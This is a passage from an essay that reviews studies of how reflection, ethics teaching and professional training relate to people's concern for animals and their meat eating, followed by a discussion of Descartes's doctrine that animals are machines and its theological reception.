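*Analytic cognitive style is inversely related to meat consumption* (Bègue and Vezirian, 2023) compared scores on the test with diet in two studies with 7,283 participants altogether. In the first, people with higher scores were more likely to call themselves vegetarian and to avoid meat and fish, and less likely to believe that eating meat is normal and necessary for health. These links held after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and, in the second study, for self-esteem and need for cognition (how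 much people enjoy thinking). Bègue and Vezirian describe the effect as small.

They had expected it because most people eat meat by default, and people who stop to think are less likely to go along with a default. This explanation doesn't require any concern for animals, and it is close to Deary's suggestion that clever people make unusual cultural choices. The belief that meat is necessary for health is also a claim of fact, and someone who gives it up loses a reason for eating meat without necessarily gaining sympathy for animals.

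Bègue and Vezirian returned to the subject in 2025 with *Meatless but not mindless*, a paper on thinking style and motives for avoiding meat. In *How Do Vegetarians Make Pro-Environmental Decisions Unrelated to Food Choice?*, Bollen, Knoch and Berger (2026) summarise the two papers together as finding that vegetarians are more inclined to resist an intuitive answer and think it over.

An experiment by Bollen and colleagues suggests what some vegetarians may be thinking about. British and American participants made 25 choices between an option that paid them more and one that caused lower carbon emissions. The choices had real effects because the researchers bought and retired carbon permits according to a choice picked at random. Vegetarians chose lower emissions more often than other people did, particularly when this cost them a lot or helped the climate only a little. They also spent more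 time looking at the carbon figures. These differences shrank when the researchers adjusted for environmental attitudes. A reflective person who gives up meat may therefore have been thinking about the climate, and the same concern can also lead people to eat more chicken instead of beef.

Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, studied a group whose motives are clearer: people who gave up meat as children while the rest of their family kept eating it. They surveyed 385 American adults, including 111 who had done this before the age of ten, 97 who had been vegetarian along with at least one family member, and 177 who had eaten meat as children. Ninety-two of the 111 who gave up meat independently said they did it for the animals.

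They were no more reflective than the other two groups. Out of four puzzles, they solved 2.16 on average, compared with 2.24 for those from vegetarian families and 2.29 for those who had eaten meat as children. But they were less speciesist, averaging 1.29 on the Speciesism Scale against 2.19 for the childhood meat-eaters, and they scored higher on empathy and compassion. The researchers had recruited partly through vegetarian groups online, so many of the childhood meat-eaters in the sample had since become vegetarian. Excluding those who had done so did not change the result for reflection.

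Wilks and colleagues also tested 236 children aged eight to eleven. Those who had themselves chosen to be vegetarian solved an average of 1.08 puzzles, compared with 0.93 for those who ate meat. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The two sets of findings can both be right. Four puzzles measure reflection imprecisely, and a few hundred people are too few to reveal a small effect that shows up among several thousand. When Wilks and colleagues compared everyone who had given up meat in childhood for the animals' sake with all the other adults, the plausible difference ranged from the childhood group solving 0.32 fewer puzzles to solving 0.17 more. That range allows for a slight advantage in reflection but not a large one. Reflection may also matter more for adults who change a decades-old habit than for a seven-year-old who has just learned where meat comes from.

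### What happens when people are told to deliberate

Correlations don't show whether thinking harder would change anyone's attitude. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, tested this by telling some participants to rely on reason and others on emotion. In their first study, 660 Americans had to choose which of two beings to help. Some chose between a human and a very intelligent chimpanzee, and others between a dog and a pig. They answered on a scale where 7 meant definitely helping the human or the dog, and 4 meant tossing a coin.

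Participants told to reason favoured the dog less than those told to follow their feelings (5.23 compared with 6.15), but favoured the human more (6.42 compared with 5.97).

The same thing happened when 508 other people divided an imaginary $100 between two charities. Choosing between dogs and pigs, people who relied on emotion gave the pigs about $26, while those who relied on reason gave them about $37. Choosing between humans and animals, people who relied on emotion gave the animals about $45, while those who relied on reason gave them only about $27. Caviola and Capraro also found that participants, on average, liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans mattered much more morally. They liked dogs far more than pigs but thought dogs mattered only slightly more. People who relied on reason therefore seem to have given according to who they thought mattered morally, while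 those who relied on emotion gave according to whom they liked.

Singer would welcome the result for dogs and pigs. People who think about the two animals can find little reason to rank one above the other, and they treat them more alike. But because the sum of money was fixed, the result can't show whether people had come to care more about pigs or less about dogs. The result for humans and animals is harder for him to accept, since it suggests that ordinary people who reason about animals conclude that humans come first.

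The experiment had no group that received neither instruction, so deliberation may have raised the priority of humans, or emotion may have lowered it. The instruction also gave participants a hint by telling them that many people believe reason (or emotion) leads to good decisions. And a minute of deliberation about a question few people have studied may only bring up opinions participants already hold.

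### Why children rank humans lower than adults do

Adults are more inclined than young children to put humans first, even though they know more and reason better. This suggests that knowledge and reasoning ability are not enough to widen concern to animals.

In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues told adults and children aged six to ten a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants then saw pairs of sinking boats and chose which to save, or said they could not decide. Because the story separated cleverness from species, the researchers could test whether people favour humans for being clever or for being human.

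In one choice, the American sample of 64 adults and 58 children could save either a clever person or an equally clever monkey. The reported averages and spreads imply that about 66% of the adults saved the person, 3% saved the monkey and 31% could not decide. Among the children, about 36% saved the person, 22% saved the monkey and 41% could not decide. In a Spanish sample of 91 adults and 94 children, adults also preferred the person more strongly than children did. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries tended to save the monkey, while adults leaned slightly towards the person.

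American adults also preferred to save a clever person over a less clever one, but American children showed no preference. In Spain, children favoured the clever person about as much as adults did. So there is no firm evidence that people give more weight to intelligence as they grow up, though their preference for their own species does seem to strengthen.

Spanish children and adults, however, did not differ significantly when they had to choose between one person and five monkeys. A choice between boats measures relative priorities, so a child who saves the monkey may just care less than an adult does about the stranger in the other boat. The study also compared different people at one time, so today's children may still rank humans lower at forty than today's adults do.

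If the change does come with age, the most likely cause is what people learn from those around them. Caviola and colleagues cite earlier research in which children were less likely than adults to classify farm animals as food. By adulthood, most people have eaten thousands of meals containing meat and have had years to absorb the view that this is acceptable. Their ability to reason has also grown, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. It does show that better reasoning is not enough to overcome the other influences on people as they grow up.

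### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

The best evidence about cause comes from university classrooms. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an 11-minute film promoting vegetarianism, with footage from factory farms. The other group read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity.

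All three researchers expected the class to change students' opinions. Singer and Cokelet also expected students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel did not, partly because his earlier research had found that ethics professors eat meat about as often as other professors do.

In a later anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. According to Scientific American, the students did not know about this, so they had no reason to change what they bought to impress anyone. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat ethics group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Among all purchases, it fell from 28% to 25% in the meat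 ethics group.

Schwitzgebel was wrong about the purchases, though the effect was modest. The researchers found that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell by about 7 percentage points, from 52%. The class could have caused a fall of that size by persuading 14 in every 100 students to stop buying meat on campus (0.14 × 52 ≈ 7), or by persuading every student to give up one meat meal in seven.

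The trial had some weaknesses. The researchers could not fully randomise which discussion group students joined, and they had not planned the analysis of receipts in advance. Every teaching assistant who taught the meat ethics classes was a vegetarian, so students may have been responding to a likeable example as much as to an argument.

The same researchers ran a second trial in 2019 to address some of these problems, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). They used teaching assistants with varied diets and gave the Rachels article to all 730 students, but showed the film in only half of the discussion groups. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after. When given the chance, 39% of students anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours.

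Receipts were available for only 113 of these students. The share of their larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it stayed constant among 226 students not taking the courses. This comparison is weaker than the one in the first trial, because students who choose philosophy may differ from those who don't. But the two trials have different weaknesses and similar results, so the effect is more likely to be real.

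The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions or pledges, though it may have reduced their meat purchases further. So the reading and discussion seem able to change minds without shocking pictures. Reasoning may not have been the only cause, because Rachels's article describes animals' suffering as well as drawing a conclusion from it, and students also heard their classmates' opinions. In terms of the earlier model, the class may have raised *K*, how well students grasped that the animals suffer, and relied on sympathy they already had.

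A similar fall in meat purchases can occur without any appeal to animal welfare. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a trial by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught some economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58% to about 54% of those students' purchases. Students who chose meatless meals after the class may have been thinking of the climate or their own health.

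These trials can separate the effect of hearing an argument from the effect of intelligence, which surveys cannot do. The class did not make the students more intelligent, but it introduced an argument that many of them had probably never considered. Someone who has heard the case against factory farming may change what she eats, while a more intelligent person who has not heard it may give the matter no thought. To find out whether intelligence also matters, researchers would need to test whether more intelligent students change their minds more after the same class.

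The trials also help to explain the deliberation experiments. Caviola and Capraro told people to reason but gave them nothing new to reason about, and they put humans further ahead of animals than people who relied on emotion did. Schwitzgebel and colleagues supplied an argument, and students shifted in favour of animals. But the students read an article against eating meat and none in its defence, although teaching assistants raised objections in class. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. Singer can take this agreement as a sign that good reasoning leads to concern for animals. A sceptic can answer that philosophers who already care about animals are the most likely to write about them.

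It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that it persisted for at least several weeks in the first trial. At Occidental, the researchers followed purchases for a whole academic year, and by the end of it students were buying about as much meat as before. In the second Riverside trial, the researchers planned to look for effects after a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from collecting the data.

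## How ethicists, veterinarians and animal scientists regard and treat animals

Students in the Riverside trials spent less than an hour discussing the ethics of eating meat. Ethics professors may return to such arguments for decades, and veterinarians and animal scientists spend their careers learning about animals. Nearly all these professionals have advanced degrees, so comparing them provides little evidence about general intelligence, but it can show whether skill in moral argument or knowledge of animals is associated with greater concern.

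### What ethics professors say and what they eat

In early 2009, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust sent a questionnaire to professors at universities in five American states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, a response rate of 58%. They described the results in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) and published a final version as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014).

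Respondents rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a scale from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good). They later stated how many of their meals each week contained such meat and whether their last evening meal included any.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating no mammal meat | 27% | 20% | 13% |
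| Average meals with mammal meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ate mammal meat at last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating mammals bad, and twice as likely to say they ate none. The two groups differed much less in whether they had eaten mammal meat the evening before. Given the sample sizes, the true share of ethicists who had done so could plausibly be anywhere from 18 percentage points lower than the other professors' share to 2 points higher.

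The question about one meal is probably the most reliable, because people seem to have understated their weekly total. Among those who reported eating mammal meat once a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening. If their totals were accurate, the figure would have been at most 14%. Ethicists showed this bias about as much as everyone else.

It is tempting to conclude that ethicists ignore their own opinions more than other people do, but the figures don't support that. Among ethicists who called eating mammals bad, 27% had eaten one at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. Among professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23% and 51%. In both groups, people who disapproved were about half as likely to have eaten meat. If ethicists had behaved exactly like professors outside philosophy who shared their opinion, the proportion eating mammal meat would have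 been

0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × 51% ≈ 34%,

which is close to the actual 37%. So the large difference in opinion produced a small difference in conduct mainly because, in any group, many people who disapprove of meat still eat it. This calculation is rough, since only about 32 of the professors outside philosophy disapproved.

Much of the link between professors' opinions about eating meat and their diets comes from those who eat no mammals. In a blog post about the survey, *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat* (2010), Schwitzgebel reported that 78% of those who ate no mammals called eating them bad, compared with 32% of those who sometimes ate meat. Among the meat-eaters, opinion had little or no relation to how much meat they ate.

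The same survey covered blood donation, which Singer had used as an example of the limits of reason. Ethicists were more likely than professors outside philosophy to call it good (84% compared with 72%), but among those eligible, only 13% of ethicists and 10% of the others had donated since the start of 2008. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (2013), Rust and Schwitzgebel say their studies challenge the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour.

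Diet may be a partial exception. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schoenegger and Wagner repeated much of the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Their results were mostly similar, but ethicists there were more likely than other professors to be vegetarian. Together with the American figures on people who ate no mammals, this suggests that ethicists give up meat somewhat more often.

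It is harder to tell whether studying ethics is the reason. People who already worry about animals may be drawn to the subject, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish them from people who were persuaded by the arguments. The classroom trials make it more plausible that arguments have some influence, because they compared groups of students who were similar beforehand.

The results also count against the idea that people skilled in argument use that skill mainly to excuse themselves. If they did, ethicists who eat meat would be expected to find it acceptable, but about 16% of all the American ethicists had both condemned eating mammals and eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with about 4% of professors outside philosophy.

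### Whether veterinary training hardens students

Veterinary students learn how animals' bodies and brains work, and many choose the profession because they like animals. Yet *Veterinary education and students' attitudes towards animal welfare* (Paul and Podberscek, 2000) found that students in the later years of training at two British universities rated dogs, cats and cows as less sentient than students in earlier years did. *Harder attitude as vet students train* (Farmers Weekly, 2000) reported that students generally still believed animals could suffer hunger, pain and fear, but older students were less likely to think animals could suffer boredom.

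One explanation is that students pick up a detached attitude from their teachers and colleagues along with the scientific facts. Sociologists of medicine call such unofficial lessons the "hidden curriculum". But Paul and Podberscek compared students in different years rather than following the same students over time, so the final-year students may already have had lower opinions of animals' minds when they started the course.

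Elizabeth Paul later helped to test this in *Students' beliefs in animal sentience* (Clarke, Main and Paul, 2017), which surveyed 297 first-year veterinary students at the University of Bristol, and 218 of them again shortly before their final examinations. Students rated the sentience of ten species from 1 (not at all sentient) to 9 (just like humans), with sentience defined as the capacity to feel.

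The average rating for dogs was 7.44 in the first year and 7.31 in the last, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sheep scored 5.94 both times. Ratings rose from 6.68 to 6.86 for pigs and fell from 3.37 to 3.03 for bees, while the other species showed no reliable change. However, students who enrolled in different years gave clearly different ratings to cats, sheep, rabbits and chickens. These differences could have misled anyone who compared first-year and final-year students in a single survey.

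The Bristol study therefore shows that veterinary training need not reduce belief in animal sentience, but the earlier finding could still have been right for its time. Courses changed a good deal after the 1990s, and other universities may have different cultures. Faunalytics' *The Perception Of Animal Pain By Veterinary Students* summarises a Finnish survey in which students further into the course thought animals felt more pain, the opposite of a hardening effect.

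The Bristol questionnaire also did not measure concern. A student can still believe that a cow feels pain while becoming less upset by it. Among 150 veterinary students at Charles Sturt University in Australia, fifth-years reported less empathy with animals than first-years did, although this study also compared different students rather than following the same ones over time. Some loss of distress may even help animals, since a surgeon has to cut into them to treat them.

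Attitudes also depend on which animals the questions are about. Croatian students in their final year gave less sympathetic answers about farm animals than first-years did on most questions. *Opinions towards Companion Animals and Their Welfare*, a survey of the Croatian course, found strongly positive opinions about dogs and cats in all six years. If students had become less sympathetic to animals in general, their opinions about dogs and cats should have worsened too.

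### Differences that exist before training

Some differences among veterinarians exist before they start university. Faunalytics' *Veterinary Students' Attitudes To Animals* describes a survey of 329 first-year students at the University of Pennsylvania, taken on the first day of a veterinary ethics course. Men were more likely than women to want to work with food animals, and women were more concerned about possible suffering. If men disproportionately enter farm practice, farm vets will on average be less concerned than other vets, even if their work doesn't change them.

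Other surveys have found a more direct link between career plans and attitudes. Levine, Mills and Houpt, in *Attitudes of veterinary students at one US college*, found that students who planned to work with food animals considered more standard farm procedures humane. An Italian survey states a similar finding in its title, *Familiarity and Interest in Working with Livestock Decreases the Odds of Having Positive Attitudes towards Non-Human Animals*. Familiarity with livestock often comes from childhood, so a student from a farming family may have absorbed the industry's outlook, and depended on its income, long before choosing a degree.

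Beliefs about animals' minds seem to matter less than one might expect. In *Attitudes towards animals and belief in animal mind among first-year veterinary students*, Robbins, Danielson and colleagues (2021) found that belief in animal mind accounted for 3% of the variation in students' attitudes, while background characteristics accounted for 49%. In the earlier model, *K*, how well someone grasps that an animal suffers, may vary too little among veterinary students to explain why some care more than others, since nearly all of them accept that cows have feelings.

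Teaching can still change attitudes. *Can teaching veterinary and animal science students about animal welfare affect their attitude toward animals* compared students' attitudes before and after a welfare course. Some scores rose among veterinary students, but none did among animal science students, who were learning about similar animals for different careers. The two groups may have differed in how willing they were to change their minds, since the students had chosen their own degrees.

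### Animal scientists and the practices of their own field

Animal science departments train many of the people who run American farms and advise the industry. Heleski, Mertig and Zanella (2004) surveyed faculty in these departments across the United States for *Assessing attitudes toward farm animal welfare*, and 446 of them (45%) responded.

Almost all of them supported general welfare principles, and 97% agreed that farm animals should be free from unnecessary pain or discomfort. But only 32% considered castration without anaesthetic a concern, and 34% thought that such painful procedures should require anaesthesia. Some asked in comments how anyone could know the animal was in pain. By then, researchers had recorded raised stress hormones, more frequent cries and abnormal postures in animals undergoing these operations.

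The word "unnecessary" allows this combination of answers, because someone who thinks anaesthetic is too slow or expensive for routine use can call the pain necessary. The faculty also agreed less on principles that would be costly to follow. While 94% agreed that animals should have enough room to lie down, only 53% agreed that they should have room to move around freely.

When Heleski and colleagues asked scientists whether the main production methods gave animals an appropriate level of welfare, 87% agreed for beef cattle, 66% for pigs and 51% for laying hens. This ranking is reassuring about the scientists' judgment, because American farmers kept hens and pigs in much closer confinement than beef cattle.

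Specialists, however, worried less than their colleagues about several practices in their own industry. Faculty who worked on poultry were less concerned about trimming birds' beaks and toes, and those who worked on pigs were less concerned about early weaning and gestation crates (sow stalls). Heleski and colleagues suggest that people may avoid the discomfort of cognitive dissonance by rationalising what they have done or taught. They did not measure this discomfort, and they say the idea needs testing.

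Dairy specialists, by contrast, tended to be more concerned than others about lameness in cows, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Lame cows usually give less milk, so a dairy scientist can worry about them without questioning how the industry makes money. Beak trimming and gestation crates are different, because farmers adopted them to make crowded or confined housing workable.

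The same researchers put their questions to 157 veterinary college faculty who worked with large animals. The two groups had almost identical beliefs about animals. For example, 63% of the veterinary faculty and 61% of the animal scientists thought farm animals could feel something like boredom, and over 90% of each thought they had individual temperaments. But they disagreed about what to do:

| Agreed or strongly agreed | Veterinary faculty | Animal science faculty |
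|---|---|---|
| Farm animals can feel something like boredom | 63% | 61% |
| Laying hens have an appropriate level of welfare | 32% | 51% |
| Painful procedures should require anaesthesia | 56% | 34% |
| Would pay slightly more for higher-welfare products | 66% | 40% |

The veterinary faculty included more women and more political liberals, two groups that tended to be more concerned, but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and politics. Fewer than a third of the veterinary faculty responded, and those who cared about welfare may have been more likely to do so. If the difference is real, beliefs about what animals feel do not explain it. Veterinarians may put more weight on pain because treating it is their job, whereas animal scientists often work on producing more food at lower cost.

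### Scientists who experiment on animals or study their behaviour

In *Science versus Human Welfare?*, Knight, Vrij and colleagues (2009) compared the views of scientists, animal welfare campaigners and members of the public, 372 people in all. They asked about four uses of animals and the mental capacities of 13 kinds of animal. Scientists and campaigners held opposing views on every measure, with the public in between.

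The scientists still believed that most of the animals had at least a moderate capacity to feel and that some had at least a moderate capacity to think. They supported using animals in medical research but not for dissection, entertainment or personal decoration. Campaigners opposed all four uses.

Professional interest could explain why the scientists made an exception for research. But medical research also has the strongest claim of any use of animals to saving human lives, so people with no connection to a laboratory might make the same exception. The scientists' opposition to dissection is weak evidence against the simplest version of the professional explanation, since dissection is a traditional part of scientific training. The comparison with campaigners is poor evidence about the effect of knowledge, because people become campaigners when they already care about animals.

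Researchers who study animal behaviour have less reason to play down animals' minds, and most of them attribute emotions to a wide range of animals. For *Animal emotions and consciousness* (2024), Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues surveyed 100 such researchers, 45 of them graduate students. Of those surveyed, 98% thought most or all non-human primates have emotions that shape their behaviour. The figure was 89% for other mammals, 78% for birds, 72% for octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and 53% for fish. About a quarter thought the same of most insects, but two thirds thought at least some insects have emotions.

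The figures for consciousness, which the survey defined as an animal's awareness of its own existence, were lower, at 92% for primates, 73% for other mammals and 61% for birds. An animal could feel pain without meeting this demanding definition.

The answers depended heavily on how sure the researchers were. Across the eight groups of animals, average confidence accounted for 92% of the variation in how widely respondents attributed emotions. When respondents were unsure, they tended to assume that emotions were absent. One, who attributed consciousness only to humans, explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." Refusing to guess may be reasonable when publishing a finding, but someone deciding how to treat fish might prefer to allow for the chance that fish feel something.

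Experts still favored animals that resemble humans. Although 81% of respondents said an animal need not be closely related to humans to have emotions, 68% said an animal's closeness to humans had influenced their answers.

Zipple and colleagues recruited partly through social media and warn that people with a strong interest in animal emotions were probably more likely to take part. They also did not survey the public, so they can't show that experts attribute more emotion to animals than other people do.

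Researchers who agree about an animal's mind can still disagree about how they may treat the animal. In 2022, a scientist published a study of whether monkey mothers would become attached to soft toys after other researchers had removed their infants. More than 260 researchers signed a letter arguing that, because of the suffering involved, it was unethical to publish any work based on the separations. Nearly everyone in the survey believed that primates have emotions, so a dispute like this is probably about how to weigh the animals' distress against what scientists might learn.

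### How to tell the explanations apart

These patterns could arise because people with certain attitudes choose certain jobs, because training changes their attitudes, because they defend practices on which their income or reputation depends, or because they know something about animals that others do not. More than one of these explanations can apply. For example, a student who is comfortable with livestock may choose farm practice, learn its customs and later rely on farmers for work.

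Surveys at the start of a degree can detect selection, and the Pennsylvania and Italian results suggest it is substantial. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to question the same people again, as Clarke and colleagues did. Ideally, they would also follow students on unrelated courses over the same years, in case everyone's opinions were changing. They could also choose at random which students take a welfare course first, and compare the groups before the rest take it.

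The effect of depending on animals for a living is harder to isolate. Hötzel, Nogueira and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Interpretive Summary*, a review of research on farmers, that farmers see animals' emotions and opportunity to live naturally as important, but tend to put productivity and health first in practical decisions. Farmers who ignored costs might go out of business, so those who remain would show this pattern even if the work had never changed anyone's values.

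The animal scientists' specialities allow a better test, because researchers can ask each group about its own industry and another. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of concern, poultry specialists average 4 for beak trimming and 6 for gestation crates, while pig specialists average 6 for beak trimming and 4 for crates. Both groups average 5 overall, so a general difference in compassion between them could not explain why each is more lenient about its own industry.

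Knowledge, rather than interest, could still explain why specialists worry less about practices used on the animals they study. Poultry specialists may be less worried about beak trimming because they have seen hens peck one another to death, and pig specialists may know that sows fight when housed together. To separate knowledge from interest, researchers could compare industry scientists with equally expert welfare scientists whom the industry does not fund. They could also give randomly chosen specialists strong new evidence that a procedure hurts, and see whether pig specialists respond less to evidence about pigs than to equally strong evidence about hens.

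Career changes would provide another test. If specialists defend a practice because their work depends on it, some should become more critical after they retire or change fields, even if they learn nothing new about the animals. If they defend it because of what they know, their opinions should mostly stay the same.

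## Descartes and the doctrine that animals are machines

In 1637, René Descartes, the French philosopher who helped invent coordinate geometry, argued that animals are machines without minds. Most of his followers concluded that a dog that yelps when beaten feels no pain. For most of a century, the doctrine attracted some of the best philosophers in Europe, while others of similar ability thought it absurd.

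### The argument from speech and reason

Most earlier philosophers had also denied that animals can reason, but thought animals perceive and feel. Followers of Aristotle gave animals a "sensitive soul", which made sensation possible and died with the body. Descartes rejected such souls because he wanted to explain the material world entirely by the size, shape and motion of its parts. As Gary Hatfield explains in *Animals* (2008), Descartes recognised only matter, which takes up space but cannot think, and minds, which think but take up no space.

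Descartes made his case about animals in part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) and in letters to the Marquess of Newcastle (1646) and the English philosopher Henry More (1649), both translated in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013). He began by arguing that a body can do much without thought. People who fall, for example, put their hands in front of their heads even if they have resolved not to. He inferred that nerves, muscles and "animal spirits", a very fine fluid that he believed moved the muscles, could produce everything animals do, much as wheels and springs move a clock.

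If a machine could behave just like an animal, an animal's ordinary behaviour cannot prove that it has a mind. Descartes thought two abilities would prove it. One is using words or other signs that fit the situation and express more than a passion such as fear or hunger. A magpie can learn to say hello to its mistress, but only if she regularly rewards it with food, so the word expresses its hope of eating. Deaf people who cannot speak, by contrast, invent signs for their thoughts. The other ability is reason, which Descartes called a "universal instrument" because it works in any situation. Bees build honeycombs better than people could but fail at many other tasks, which suggested to him that they work by built-in mechanisms.

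Descartes concluded that animals have no minds. Since he counted feeling as a kind of thought, he denied them feeling too. In a letter of 1640 that Hatfield quotes, he wrote that pain exists only in the understanding, and that animals have only the outward movements that accompany it in humans. He also argued on religious grounds that if animals thought as people do, they would have immortal souls, which he could not believe of oysters and sponges.

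Descartes believed he was correcting a prejudice. He told More that the belief people are most used to is that animals think, because they have held it since early childhood. So reflective thinking, which Bègue and Vezirian linked to eating less meat, can also lead someone to dismiss good evidence of suffering, such as a dog's yelp.

### Where the argument is weak

Descartes thought that the human body is also a machine, and humans feel pain. Showing that an animal's body works mechanically therefore does not show that the animal feels nothing.

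Lack of speech is poor evidence that an animal has no mind, even though speech is good evidence of one. Descartes accepted that infants think, as John Cottingham notes in *A Brute to the Brutes?* (1978), so he had to rely on their capacity to learn a language later. His test also excludes the most important evidence of suffering. An animal that felt pain but had no general thoughts to share would cry out, struggle and avoid whatever had hurt it. Dogs do all of this, but Descartes set it aside because he thought it expressed only a passion.

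The argument from reason has a similar gap. An animal that solves some problems and fails at others may have a limited ability to reason rather than none.

Even if animals had no reason, they might still feel. Descartes ruled this out by claiming that intellect is the essential property of every mind, so nothing can have sensations without also having understanding. Hatfield asks why God could not have created lesser minds that had sensations and appetites but no general concepts. Descartes admitted that intellect comes in degrees, which makes it harder for him to exclude such minds. His remark about oysters doesn't help him either, because it assumes that if any animal has a mind, all do, even though a dog has a brain and a sponge doesn't.

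Without these claims, Descartes could still appeal to simplicity. If mechanism explains everything animals do, there is no need to suppose that they also have feelings. But he had only conjectures about how fluid flowing through the nerves might make a dog seek food or recognise its owner, so he was comparing the familiar explanation, that the dog has feelings, with a simpler one he had not yet worked out.

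### Whether Descartes denied that animals feel

Cottingham disputes the usual view of Descartes by separating seven claims about animals. He argues that Descartes held five of them, namely that animals are machines, that they are automata, and that they lack thought, language and self-consciousness. In Cottingham's reading, Descartes was unclear about the sixth, that animals have no consciousness, and never asserted the seventh, that they feel nothing at all. In the seventeenth century "automaton" probably meant only something that moves itself, and the philosopher Leibniz called the human soul a spiritual automaton. Cottingham's best evidence is in Descartes's letters, which mention the fear, hope and joy of animals. In one, Descartes tells More that he does not deny animals sensation "in so far as it depends on a bodily organ".

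Cottingham admits that this clashes with the rest of Descartes's philosophy. If everything is either mind or matter, and animals have no minds, their hunger can only be something like the contraction of muscles. He concludes that Descartes was inconsistent and had trouble explaining feelings even in humans, because they seem to belong to both mind and body.

In *Descartes on Animals* (1992), Peter Harrison argues that the letters are consistent. Descartes used words such as "sensation" and "passion" for bodily processes that need not be conscious. In a person, fear includes both a feeling and bodily changes that prepare the legs to run, but in an animal it consists only of the bodily changes. Harrison agrees with the traditional reading on this point, but he thinks Descartes was less certain than that reading suggests. Descartes told More that nobody can prove that animals lack thought, because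 the human mind cannot reach into their hearts, so Harrison calls him cautiously agnostic.

Harrison also points out that Descartes had a dog, Monsieur Grat, that he was fond of and took on walks. But in a 1638 letter, Descartes described cutting open live rabbits to study the heart, so his conduct fits either reading.

The traditional reading fits the texts best, as long as it allows that by 1649 Descartes thought it probable rather than certain that animals have no feeling. He ended his argument to More by saying that his opinion clears people of any suspicion of crime when they kill or eat animals. As Hatfield observes, this would be little comfort if animals could suffer.

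Although the remark looks like motivated reasoning, Descartes seems to have cared more about his physics and the immortality of the human soul than about justifying eating meat. He did not rely on another convenient belief, taught by Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, that animals exist for human use. Anyone who accepted it could eat meat with a clear conscience while admitting that animals feel. But Descartes held that nobody can know God's purposes, and he thought it ridiculous to assume in physics that God made everything for human benefit.

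### How the doctrine solved a theological problem

The French priest Nicolas Malebranche (1638–1715), the most influential of Descartes's followers, had a further reason to accept the doctrine. Augustine had taught that under a just God nobody suffers without deserving it. Humans deserve their suffering because of original sin, the guilt they inherit from Adam. But animals cannot sin and have no guilty ancestor, so their pain would make God unjust. In *God's creatures?*, Lloyd Strickland traces the argument to Nicolas Poisson, who set it out in 1670. Poisson concluded that God could not have given animals souls, and Malebranche took up the argument within a few years.

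The problem arises because four beliefs cannot all be true:

- God is just and made the animals.
- A just God would not let innocent creatures suffer.
- Animals are innocent.
- Animals suffer.

Malebranche gave up the belief that animals suffer. Strickland describes others who tried instead to reconcile animal suffering with God's justice. David Boullier argued that a just God may let an innocent creature suffer as long as its life is, on the whole, better than not existing. Jean-Pierre de Crousaz claimed that animals do not suffer much and that their pleasures far outweigh their pains. Few people took seriously Guillaume-Hyacinthe Bougeant's 1739 suggestion that animals are not innocent, because their bodies imprison the souls of devils who rebelled against God.

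Malebranche's argument depends on a demanding moral standard, since it treats the undeserved pain of a single fly as an injustice. In the earlier model of concern as *S* × *K*, someone who accepted the argument could mind suffering very much (a high *S*) and still have no concern for animals, because he believed they had no suffering to grasp (*K* = 0). As with the man without mousetraps in Lewis's example, his behavior may come from a mistaken belief about the facts rather than from callousness or kindness.

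But Malebranche decided what dogs feel largely by considering what a just God would permit, not by studying animals. He used the same method in an argument about a swallow that eats huge numbers of flies. If flies had souls, he reasoned, God would be destroying countless souls to keep one bird's body alive. A wise God would not do this, because souls are nobler than bodies, so Malebranche concluded that flies have no souls.

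### Whether the doctrine made people crueller

The most famous evidence of cruelty comes from Port-Royal, a religious community near Paris where Descartes's philosophy became fashionable. Nicolas Fontaine, a member, wrote in his memoirs that followers of Descartes beat dogs "with perfect indifference" and mocked anyone who pitied them. He said they compared the animals' cries to the noise of a mechanical spring, and nailed dogs to boards by the paws to cut them open and watch the blood circulate. The blog post *Roger du Plessis gives Antoine Arnaud the What-For* found the same English translation of this passage in more than 300 books.

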